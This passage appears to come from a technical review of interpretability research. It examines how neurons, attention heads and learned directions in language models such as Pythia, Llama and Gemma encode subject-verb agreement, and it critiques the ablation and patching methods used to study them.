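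The random units are also a fairly weak control. In a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the units for subject-verb agreement mostly in the final layers, whereas random units come from the whole model. Random units from the same layers would have been a better control. Another useful control would be to ablate the units for one phenomenon and test the model on an unrelated one.

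### Units that react to errors

A unit can encode the subject's number, as the long-range units in the LSTMs do, and still show no difference in activation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the following invented example, unit A is active when the subject is plural, unit B when the verb is plural, and unit C when the subject and verb match in number.

| Sentence | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
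|---|---|---|---|
| The key is old | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The keys are old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The key are old | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The keys is old | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, grammatical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average, ungrammatical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model needs the information in unit A to choose "are" after "The keys". But the contrast would select only unit C, which gets its value only after the model has read the verb. Even a contrast between singular and plural subjects would miss some number units if it used absolute values. The Italian unit 815, for example, is negative for singular and positive for plural, so its absolute value could be the same for both.

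Selecting units by their activations at the last token raises another problem. These models process text from left to right, so those activations affect only the prediction of what follows the sentence. They cannot change the probabilities of the words in the sentence, which determine BLiMP accuracy. Any drop in accuracy from ablating a unit must therefore come from what it does at earlier words, rather than from the activity that led the researchers to select it.

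The large drops in Gemma and Mistral show that many of the selected units do something useful at those earlier words, but not that they compute the right verb form. One could look for units that do by recording activations just before the verb, comparing singular with plural subjects, and then replacing each unit's value with its value from the other sentence in the minimal pair. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

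### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues next selected units for each phenomenon using all 1,000 pairs and compared the lists. The table gives the average percentage of units that two phenomena share.

| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.91 | 22.05 | 8.23 |
| Subject-verb | 40.29 | 23.17 | 6.78 |
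| Anaphor | 23.10 | 15.26 | 5.72 |

Two kinds of agreement thus share about three times as many units with each other as they do with other grammatical phenomena. Most other BLiMP categories show little sign of shared units. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, was selected for 52. The researchers conclude that the models have no general-purpose syntax units but treat agreement as a category of its own.

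Units that respond to any unexpected word could also produce this pattern. To test for this, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, and checked that the new sentences were still grammatical. They then selected units using the pairs of original and altered sentences. The resulting lists of units overlapped with the agreement lists by 13.33 percent.

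The overlap between agreement units and units that respond to an odd choice of word is somewhat lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, so the researchers infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is close to the 15.26 percent for anaphor agreement, and well above the 6 to 8 percent that agreement shares with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the sharing between kinds of agreement may therefore reflect sensitivity to a single unexpected word.

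The ablations do not show whether the shared units matter to more than one phenomenon, because each ablation removed a phenomenon's own units and tested that same phenomenon. Even for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, more than three quarters of the units on each list are not shared, and those units might account for most of the ablation's effect. A causal test would ablate only the shared units and check whether performance drops on both kinds of agreement, or ablate the determiner-noun units and test subject-verb agreement. The control could be to ablate an equally large set of units for an unrelated phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are mostly correlational and that the importance of the shared units still needs testing.

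*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that manipulating the components it identifies improved the models' judgements of which sentences are acceptable. This is evidence that those components affect grammatical judgements, but an overall improvement does not show that two constructions depend on the same components.

### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

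The comparisons with other languages used only Gemma and involved no ablation. For Russian, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 45 phenomena, including agreement in number, gender and case. The lists of units for agreement phenomena again overlapped more with one another than with the lists for other phenomena, but the difference was smaller than in English. Russian subject-predicate agreement shared 22.3 percent of its units with other kinds of agreement and 15.6 percent with the remaining phenomena.

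The evidence from Chinese is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the tests covered pronouns and classifiers, the words that link a numeral to a noun and vary with the kind of object. Number agreement in pronouns formed a coherent category, with a 31.8 percent overlap in units between its phenomena. But classifier agreement shared only 0.5 percent of its units with the other kinds of agreement, less than the 2.1 percent it shared with unrelated phenomena.

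Agreement units overlapped by 10.0 percent between English and Russian and by 2.2 percent between English and Chinese, where chance is 1 percent. Units for both kinds of Chinese pronoun agreement overlapped with English agreement units by about 1 percent, no more than with units for English phenomena unrelated to agreement, and only Chinese classifier units showed a clearly higher overlap.

A larger comparison used sentence pairs that test subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages' units ranged from 72 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. For 57 languages, similarity could be computed from a database of grammatical features. Across 1,586 pairs, more similar languages tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

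The relationship is moderate, and the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸³ exaggerates its certainty because each language appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Similar languages also tend to have related vocabularies. Mueller and colleagues had likewise found that most of XGLM's top agreement neurons differed between languages.

### Other ways to choose the units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe earlier work by Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), who scored each unit by how much more strongly it distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon than for others. This selects more specifically than a simple contrast, which also picks up units that respond to errors of every kind. Duan and colleagues followed the high-scoring units through training and found that ablating them raised the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences. The model could still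 prefer grammatical sentences as much as before if its perplexity on ungrammatical ones also rose.

Another option is to skip the contrast and rank units by how much ablating them reduces accuracy. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) sets one component at a time to zero and records the change in accuracy on each BLiMP test. This measures every component's effect, but it requires a separate run for each one and can miss components that compensate for each other's loss.

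The measure used to rank units can change the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to English or Chinese in 17 models, ranking them by activation multiplied by gradient. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but ablating the English units hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. With another measure of importance, the only finding that held was that most models have some language-specific units. Which language had them, and how cleanly they separated from the rest, depended on the measure.

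### Neurons that use negative values

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, avoided the problem of error detectors by selecting neurons without a grammatical contrast. They examined the pre-activations of neurons in the MLP block, which are the neurons' values just before the nonlinear function. Older networks often used a function that turns every negative value into zero. Many current models instead use SiLU, which multiplies x by σ(x). SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −4 into −0.07, so two negative inputs can still produce different outputs.

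The researchers ran Wikipedia text through each model and rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured how much the distribution of these values differed from a bell curve using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different values for similar inputs. One such neuron in Pythia-1.4B separates "for" from "the", often by giving both words negative values of different sizes.

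Kong and colleagues then took the 1 percent of neurons in each layer with the largest distance and replaced their negative pre-activations with zero, leaving positive ones unchanged. To check that any loss of grammatical ability was not just general damage, they did the same to neurons with the smallest distance, adding more until the model's perplexity rose as much as it had in the first ablation. This took 40 percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50 percent in Mistral-7B and 20 percent in Qwen3 8B.

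The table gives accuracy in percent. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) tests subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the average over eight tests of other abilities, including science questions and common sense.

| Model | Condition | BLiMP | TSE | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
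| Llama | Intact | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| | Top 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| | Matched control | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | Intact | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| | Top 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| | Matched control | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | Intact | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| | Top 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| | Matched control | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing the top 1 percent of neurons brought accuracy on TSE close to chance but did much less harm to other abilities. The control showed the reverse pattern. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation. It is strong evidence against general damage, and a better test of specificity than a comparison with random units alone. In Qwen, however, changing the top neurons harmed other abilities about as much as the control did, and the two differed little in their effect on grammar.

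The measured damage also differs between the two grammar tests. Llama lost 29 points on TSE but fewer than 4 on BLiMP, although both include subject-verb agreement. BLiMP covers many more constructions, so its average could partly hide a severe loss in a few of them. On BLiMP, the damage was greatest for subject-verb agreement and for ellipsis, in which a sentence omits words the reader can supply.

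These neurons probably do not specialise in the subject's number. In Llama, the extra difficulty compared with the control fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, not on nouns or main verbs. Agreement may suffer because the model no longer tracks the function words that mark the structure of the sentence.

Kong and colleagues intervened on four layers of Llama at a time and found that the earliest layers mattered most, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found their subject-verb units mainly in the final layers. These findings need not conflict, because neurons that separate function words could act in early layers, while a unit that responds to a mismatch between subject and verb needs information about both.

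Kong and colleagues also repeated the intervention on Pythia-1.4B at different points in training, this time with 5 percent of the neurons. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve, while neither control showed a clear trend. This suggests that the model comes to rely on these neurons as they develop. Other researchers have examined the same possibility for the agreement circuit.

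## Agreement neurons and attention heads traced through training

A language model can keep producing the correct verb form while the components responsible for it change. Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1b, an open model with about one billion parameters, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed. All eleven learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training. After that, the set of neurons needed to control it usually shrank from several hundred to a few dozen or fewer. In seven models, a different attention head also became the main carrier of the subject's number.

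In the fully trained Pythia-1b, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head controls most of the model's preference for the right verb. Parts of the circuit were chosen by hand, and it has much less control when an adverb comes just before the verb.

### The agreement gap, necessity and sufficiency

The main test sentences have a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". The researchers used 400 minimal pairs to find components and another 192 to test them. Their basic measure, the agreement gap G, is an average log difference:

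G = average of [ln p(verb form that fits the original sentence) − ln p(other form)]

The verb forms keep the same order for both sentences in the minimal pair, so a model that gets both right has a positive gap on the original sentence and a negative gap on its partner. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, these gaps are 3.48 and −3.48.

Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears under mean ablation. Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves towards the partner's gap when the components take their values from the partner sentence:

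necessity = (G original − G ablated) / G original

sufficiency = (G original − G swapped) / (G original − G partner)

Ablating the final circuit lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which made the right form only about twice as probable as the wrong one, down from 32 times. The circuit's necessity is therefore (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78 percent. Swapping its values moved the gap to −2.29, which made the wrong form about 10 times as probable as the right one. Its sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83 percent.

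A gap of zero means 100 percent necessity but only 50 percent sufficiency. The two scores also tend to rise together, so high scores on both are not independent confirmations. If the gap changed in proportion to the activations, and each mean activation lay halfway between the singular and plural values, ablation would move the gap half as far as swapping, and the two percentages would be equal.

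### Ranking neurons before testing them

Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons at each token position (8,192 in each of 16 layers). Testing one neuron for necessity or sufficiency takes one to two seconds, so testing every neuron at one position would take at least 36 hours for each saved version of the model. Yao and colleagues instead ranked the neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which takes about 40 seconds per position, and then intervened on the highest-ranked ones.

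Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) designed *RelP* to improve on attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong when the model's functions curve. Pythia's neurons use a function called GELU, which multiplies an input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = 1 the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so multiplying input by slope overstates the output. RelP treats Φ(1) = 0.84 as a constant, which makes the slope 0.84 and the product equal to the output. It also holds the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors at their current values.

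Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the measured effects of replacing activations, using sentences about two people. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it misses any effect a neuron has on where a head attends.

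Yao and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the modified gradient of the agreement gap, so a positive score means the neuron supports the right verb. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50 percent necessary and 50 percent sufficient. They tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the sizes below are estimates.

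### Fewer neurons, and often a different head

At step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten Pythia-410m models had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent and a median gap of 3.35. By the end of training, the median accuracy had fallen to 91.7 percent and the median gap was 3.39. The next table shows what happened inside Pythia-1b. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15. Numbering starts at 0, so layer 15 is the last of the 16 layers. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency, in percent.

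| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | 3.5 or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

Even the 555 neurons at step 2,000 are only 0.4 percent of the neurons at the subject. Most of the shrinking happened by step 8,000, and the set later grew somewhat. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. So agreement came to depend on part of the early set, with few new neurons.

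The size of a set also depends on how well RelP ranks the neurons. If RelP ranks them less accurately early in training, reaching 50 percent will take more of its top-ranked neurons, even if a smaller set would be enough. A second version of RelP, which also counts a neuron's effects through later MLP blocks, served as a check in Pythia-1b. In both versions, the top 16 neurons' share of the gain from adding 1,024 neurons to the heads was much larger at the end of training than at step 2,000. For necessity, the share rose from 12 to 52 percent in the main version and from 11 to 55 percent in the other. However, both versions rely on gradients, so they may share some errors.

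The ten Pythia-410m models each have 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. One is from the original Pythia series, and the other nine are from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to give ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

| Seed | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, step 50,000 | Neurons, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 14 | 12 | L22 H11 (69.9) | L22 H11 (65.2) |
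| 1 | 462 | 12 | 6 | L19 H15 (89.9) | L19 H15 (80.7) |
| 2 | 345 | 23 | 48 | L23 H10 (49.4) | L21 H9 (33.9) |
| 3 | 491 | 12 | 30 | L23 H11 (55.6) | L23 H0 (52.5) |
| 4 | 446 | 35 | 255 | L17 H8 (93.7) | L22 H6 (71.3) |
| 5 | 477 | 58 | 29 | L20 H15 (80.4) | L20 H15 (87.6) |
| 6 | 569 | 9 | 8 | L21 H6 (42.1) | L22 H4 (56.2) |
| 7 | 473 | 16 | 14 | L17 H3 (68.6) | L17 H3 (50.9) |
| 8 | 467 | 15 | 14 | L22 H7 (85.0) | L16 H13 (48.6) |
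| 9 | 472 | 36 | 58 | L23 H1 (58.6) | L16 H14 (32.4) |

The number of neurons drops in a consistent way across seeds, but the leading head does not always change. It stayed the same in four of the ten seeds, although the top three heads changed in every model. Agreement also did not generally become more concentrated in one head, since the leading head's score fell in eight of the ten seeds. The rise from 49.4 to 67.1 in Pythia-1b, the model the researchers examined most closely, is therefore not typical.

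Seeds 3 and 4 are the exceptions, and *PolyPythias* had already identified both as outliers because their training loss spiked. The number of neurons needed for agreement jumped at the same points in training, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. Seed 3 kept its accuracy and returned to a small set, but none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 was in the final set of 30. The same model can therefore handle agreement equally well with entirely different neurons at the subject. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, then relearned it, and training ended before the set could shrink again.

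Yao and colleagues do not know why the sets shrink. They suggest that the model first uses whatever features happen to help, and that these then serve as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit.

Neuroscientists call it "representational drift" when the neurons that carry some information change over days or weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) looks for this in the neurons that respond to elements of a programming language. It cites the Pythia results as an earlier sign of drift, but notes that such studies compared widely spaced checkpoints and had no unit of noise to judge the changes by. Apart from the two outliers, the Pythia neurons drifted little. Across the Pythia-410m models, the neurons common to all of a model's sets after step 8,000 made up a median of 85 percent of its smallest set.

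### Which head a neuron works through

In Pythia-1b, the same neurons might have kept passing on the subject's number while a different head picked it up. To check this, Yao and colleagues adapted path patching, which measures one component's effect through another. In the original procedure, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher records all activations on both sentences of a pair. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence again, with one head, the sender, set to its value from the other sentence and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records the resulting value of a chosen receiver. In a last run on the original sentence, the researcher sets only the receiver to that value, so any change in the output came along the path from sender to receiver. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned the technique into a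 general way to state and test claims about paths.

The version for Pythia removes a path instead of isolating it. The researchers swap a neuron's value and measure its sufficiency, then repeat the swap while keeping what one head passes on at its original value:

effect through the head = sufficiency of the neuron − sufficiency with the head blocked

If a neuron alone has a sufficiency of 10 percent, and blocking L13 H7 lowers this to 3 percent, then 7 percentage points went through that head. For neurons that act after the head, the researchers swap the head's output and measure how much of its effect disappears when they restore the neuron's original value.

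They did this for the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions: the subject, the preposition and the last word before the verb. Early in training, the neurons that had an effect through either head worked mainly through L15 H7. Around the middle of the transition, many worked through both heads, and by the end most worked through L13 H7. The change also allowed further processing, because neurons in layers 14 and 15 can act on what a head in layer 13 has moved, while a head in layer 15 is at the end of the network.

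L13 H7 also came to get the subject's number from both the subject and the preposition. At step 2,000, its effect was small, and hardly any of it came from the preposition. By the end of training, its connection from the subject had a sufficiency of 0.38 and its connection from the preposition had a sufficiency of 0.18. Some of the number information must therefore have moved from "guard" to "near" before it reached L13 H7.

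### Eighteen neurons and one head

The final circuit has three parts. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to the subject, attention head L13 H7 carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

The ten subject neurons detect plurals. On 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, their average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 for plurals but around −0.1 for singulars, about the same as for verbs, adjectives and other non-nouns. The singular is thus the default, which fits the models' preference for singular verbs early in training.

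Three of the eight later neurons support agreement. One is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and the other two are active after singular subjects and promote singular forms. The neuron that *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* describes in Gemma 2B handles both cases by changing the sign of its activation. Pythia's neurons are less able to do this because GELU never outputs a value below about −0.17.

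The remaining five neurons oppose agreement by favouring the wrong verb form. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Mean ablation of any one of them increased the gap by 2.7 to 7.0 percent. Ablating all five increased it by 24.7 percent, from 3.48 to about 4.34, which makes the right form about 77 times as probable as the wrong one, up from 32 times. This is direct evidence for the kind of cancellation that Mueller and colleagues inferred from their group swaps. It is unclear why training preserves these neurons. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident or serve another purpose in other sentences. Measuring how ablating them affects predictions in ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

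The researchers compared the circuit with its "scope", the same head plus all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions.

| Components | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L13 H7 alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| Circuit (18 neurons and L13 H7) | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

The circuit comes close to the whole scope's effect with only about one six-thousandth of its neurons, but most of the circuit's effect comes from the head, L13 H7. Swapping the circuit sets the head's output directly, so the ten subject neurons can add to the result only by routes that bypass the head. The 83 percent is therefore weak evidence about those ten neurons. The path patching and the tests of subject neurons without the head are better evidence. Swapping only the ten would show how much of the head's signal they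 control.

In another test, the researchers left the circuit unchanged and replaced all the other neurons in the scope with their values from a different sentence. The gap was 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, so these thousands of neurons have little influence on the verb. However, the subject's word vector and the first MLP block, which lie outside the scope, still carried the original subject's number.

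### Choices made by hand

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the circuit's neurons by hand, without a fixed procedure. They started with 21 neurons, some from the RelP ranking and some because their outputs pointed along a direction that encodes grammatical number. They then removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal changed necessity and sufficiency least. They kept strong neurons that oppose agreement because they wanted to describe the mechanism, not get the highest score. All 18 remaining neurons rank in the top 35 under two versions of RelP and under Integrated Gradients, so the selection does not depend on one scoring method. The circuit is incomplete because they intentionally left out L15 H2 and the neurons at the preposition.

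The largest omission from the circuit is the first MLP block, in layer 0. (Layer 0 here is the first transformer layer, whereas Vig and colleagues used 0 for the word embeddings.) Mean-ablating this block at the subject raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, which cuts the verb's probability to about 44 percent of its former value on average. The same ablation in layer 5 had almost no effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the first block may build the number signal, while their circuit only carries it forward.

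The loss depends only on the probability of the right verb and doesn't compare it with the wrong one. If the first block helps the model identify the word "guard" at all, ablating it could make both "is" and "are" less probable without affecting agreement in particular. Swapping the block's output between the two sentences of a minimal pair and measuring the gap between the two verbs would distinguish this general effect from a specific effect on agreement.

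### Other sentences, and the failure with adverbs

The researchers found the circuit with prepositional phrases and then tested it on other sentences.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
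| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers wrote a version of each sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82 percent sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85 percent). Sufficiency was between 81 and 88 percent when the sentences had additional adjectives or a phrase such as "At the office" before the subject.

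With an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42 percent. Swapping the circuit only reduced the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the original verb form. The original gap of 3.70 indicates that the full model handles these sentences well, so other components must contribute much to the choice of verb form. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight later neurons may be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun. They propose holding the earlier part of the circuit constant and searching for the neurons that take their place after an adverb.

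Sentences with nothing between subject and verb also differ. Inserting the circuit's values from these sentences into other sentence types gave only 53 to 59 percent sufficiency. In "The guard", the subject is the last word, so no head has to move the subject's number to another position.

### Stable methods and changing parts

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used gradients to score connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of performance.

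Their best-known result is that a model can keep the same algorithm while its parts change. In Pythia-160m, for example, one head that copied names to the output stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens of training, while others continued. Path patching showed that each type of head still contributed about as much as before. But they tested this only on sentences about two people, where the model has to choose the right name. For agreement, they reported that circuits gradually became more like the final one, even as components entered and left. They also reported that larger models tended to have larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72).

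Pythia-1b keeps one algorithm for agreement only if the algorithm is described broadly. Throughout training, neurons at the subject process its number, and an attention head moves that information to the last word. But at the end of training, the circuit relies on eight neurons after the head, and a head in the last layer leaves little room for that step.

Tigges and colleagues found no clear trend in circuit size over training, while Yao and colleagues found that the neuron sets shrink. The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues count each MLP block as one component, however many of its neurons the model uses.

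### How small a neuron circuit can be

The Pythia study follows the approach of Arora and colleagues, who used RelP to score neurons, the activations inside the MLP block. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect results on four kinds of agreement sentence. This was about as few as were needed with sparse autoencoder features. They also found small neuron circuits in two Gemma 2 models.

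They used different measures. Faithfulness is the share of the original margin that remains when they keep the circuit and ablate everything else in scope. Completeness is the share that remains when they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. They first subtract from both margins the margin that remains when they ablate everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If "everything" means the Pythia circuit's scope, that circuit's completeness would be (0.76 − 0.58) / (3.48 − 0.58) = 0.06, which is nearly perfect, although its necessity for the whole model is only 78 percent.

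Neurons in Llama have similarly divided roles. In sentences that begin "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons at the noun and the preposition mostly encode whether the subject is singular or plural, while neurons in the last layers, at the word before the verb, encode the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues seem to report the opposite for Pythia-70M, where about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the agreement behaviour but explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This is likely because they followed an earlier setup that, according to Arora and colleagues, counts components of the MLP block's output as neurons. In Llama, that choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger.

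## Neurons compared with directions and learned features

Most of the experiments so far changed individual neurons or sets of them. A model can also store the subject's number along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many activations. Each neuron then holds only part of the information and may have other functions. Researchers have therefore swapped the value along a direction while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. These swaps can control the verb's number very effectively, but swapping along a learned direction can also change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

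### Two neurons that share two functions

In this invented example, two neurons respond to four nouns.

| Noun | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum (A + B) | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 2 | −3 | −1 | 5 |
| boys | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| car | −3 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| cars | −2 | 3 | 1 | −5 |

The sum of the two neurons' values is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and the difference shows whether the noun refers to a person or a thing. Neither neuron alone is enough to tell singular from plural. Neuron A's values, from lowest to highest, belong to a singular, a plural, a singular and a plural noun, so no cut-off separates the two groups.

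Suppose later layers choose a plural verb whenever the sum is positive. Setting neuron A to zero, its mean, leaves only neuron B, so the model gets "boys" and "car" wrong but still gets "boy" and "cars" right. Counterfactual replacement of neuron A is also misleading. Giving "boy" the value from "boys" brings the sum to 0, so the model has no preference. Giving "boy" the value from "cars" brings the sum to −5, further towards the singular, although "cars" is plural.

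Changing both neurons together solves the problem. If we replace the neurons' sum for "boy" with their sum for "cars" but keep their difference for "boy", the neurons become 3 and −2, which are their values for "boys".

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn such directions, called distributed alignment search (DAS). For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

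h_new = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h is the activation vector on the original sentence and h′ is the vector on the other one. The dot product measures how far apart the two vectors are along v. In the example, v is (0.71, 0.71). Going from "boy" to "cars" changes the neurons by (−4, 6), which is 1.41 along v, so the swap adds (1, 1).

DAS finds v by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. It starts from a random direction and adjusts v to make the other sentence's verb form as probable as possible after the swap. DAS takes the replacement values from real inputs, whereas De Cao and colleagues' method learns them.

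Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes them. Swapping single hidden units gives wrong answers, but once the hidden vector is rotated back, every swap has the correct effect. In their two main experiments, neither of which involved agreement, DAS matched or outperformed the best alignment with individual neurons.

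One of those experiments also showed that a perfect result can be ambiguous. A language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found what looked like a representation of the relation between the two words, and every swap worked. Closer inspection showed that this was actually two separate representations, one for each word.

### CausalGym: seven ways to find a direction

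*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with other methods on 29 grammatical tasks, using nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Four tasks concern agreement, three of them between subject and verb. Others cover words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. Each item is a minimal pair of grammatical openings that need different continuations. For example, "The guard behind the managers" needs "is", while "The guards behind the managers" needs "are".

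For each task, Arora and colleagues learned a direction from 400 examples at every layer and at each part of the sentence, then tested it on 100 new ones. They scored a swap in the residual stream by

score = ln [p(is) / p(are) before the swap × p(are) / p(is) after it]

If "is" was four times as probable as "are" before the swap and "are" was twice as probable as "is" after it, the score is ln 8, or 2.08. The overall score is the average, over layers, of the score at each layer's best position.

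A powerful search might find a direction to produce any output, so the researchers ran a control in which they replaced the two verb forms with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control. The table gives results for Pythia-1b on agreement across a prepositional phrase and on all 29 tasks.

| Source of the direction | Agreement: score | Agreement: selectivity | All tasks: score | All tasks: selectivity |
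|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 5.81 | 4.74 | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 4.78 | 6.26 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.86 | 5.00 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Two clusters, no labels | 0.40 | 0.51 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.36 | 0.47 | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
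| Whole vector swapped | 4.91 | 6.27 | 4.23 | 4.29 |

(Selectivity can exceed the score because a swap may push the two unrelated words in the opposite direction.)

On agreement, intervening along the probe's direction was almost as effective as swapping the whole vector, even though the probe wasn't trained to change the verb. This is good evidence that a single direction carries most of the number information at the best positions. The direction along which the activations vary most had little effect, so it is not the same direction.

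DAS had the highest scores but not the highest selectivity. This is partly because DAS can learn a new direction for the output words "dog" and "give", whereas a probe that separates the same two groups of sentences does not depend on those words. DAS even found effects in a model with random weights, which has not learned any grammar.

DAS also changed the verb more than swapping the whole vector did. This is a warning sign that Arora and colleagues do not discuss. The gap was modest for agreement but much larger for some other tasks. On sentences such as "While the students dressed the comedian", where a comma after "dressed" changes the structure, DAS scored 21.13 and the whole-vector swap 4.12. Swapping the whole vector gives the model everything it would have had at that position on the other sentence. If intervening on one direction has a much larger effect, it must either leave out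 information that normally counteracts the change or create a combination that neither sentence produces.

CausalGym did not include individual units as a baseline, so it does not show how much better a direction is than the best single unit. Testing directions that put all their weight on one component of the residual stream would provide that comparison.

Yao and colleagues also found a single direction for number in each layer of Pythia-1b's residual stream, but the direction changed from layer to layer, apparently because the MLP blocks add more information about number. Within attention head L13 H7, one direction had a sufficiency of 71 percent, slightly more than the 68 percent for the whole head.

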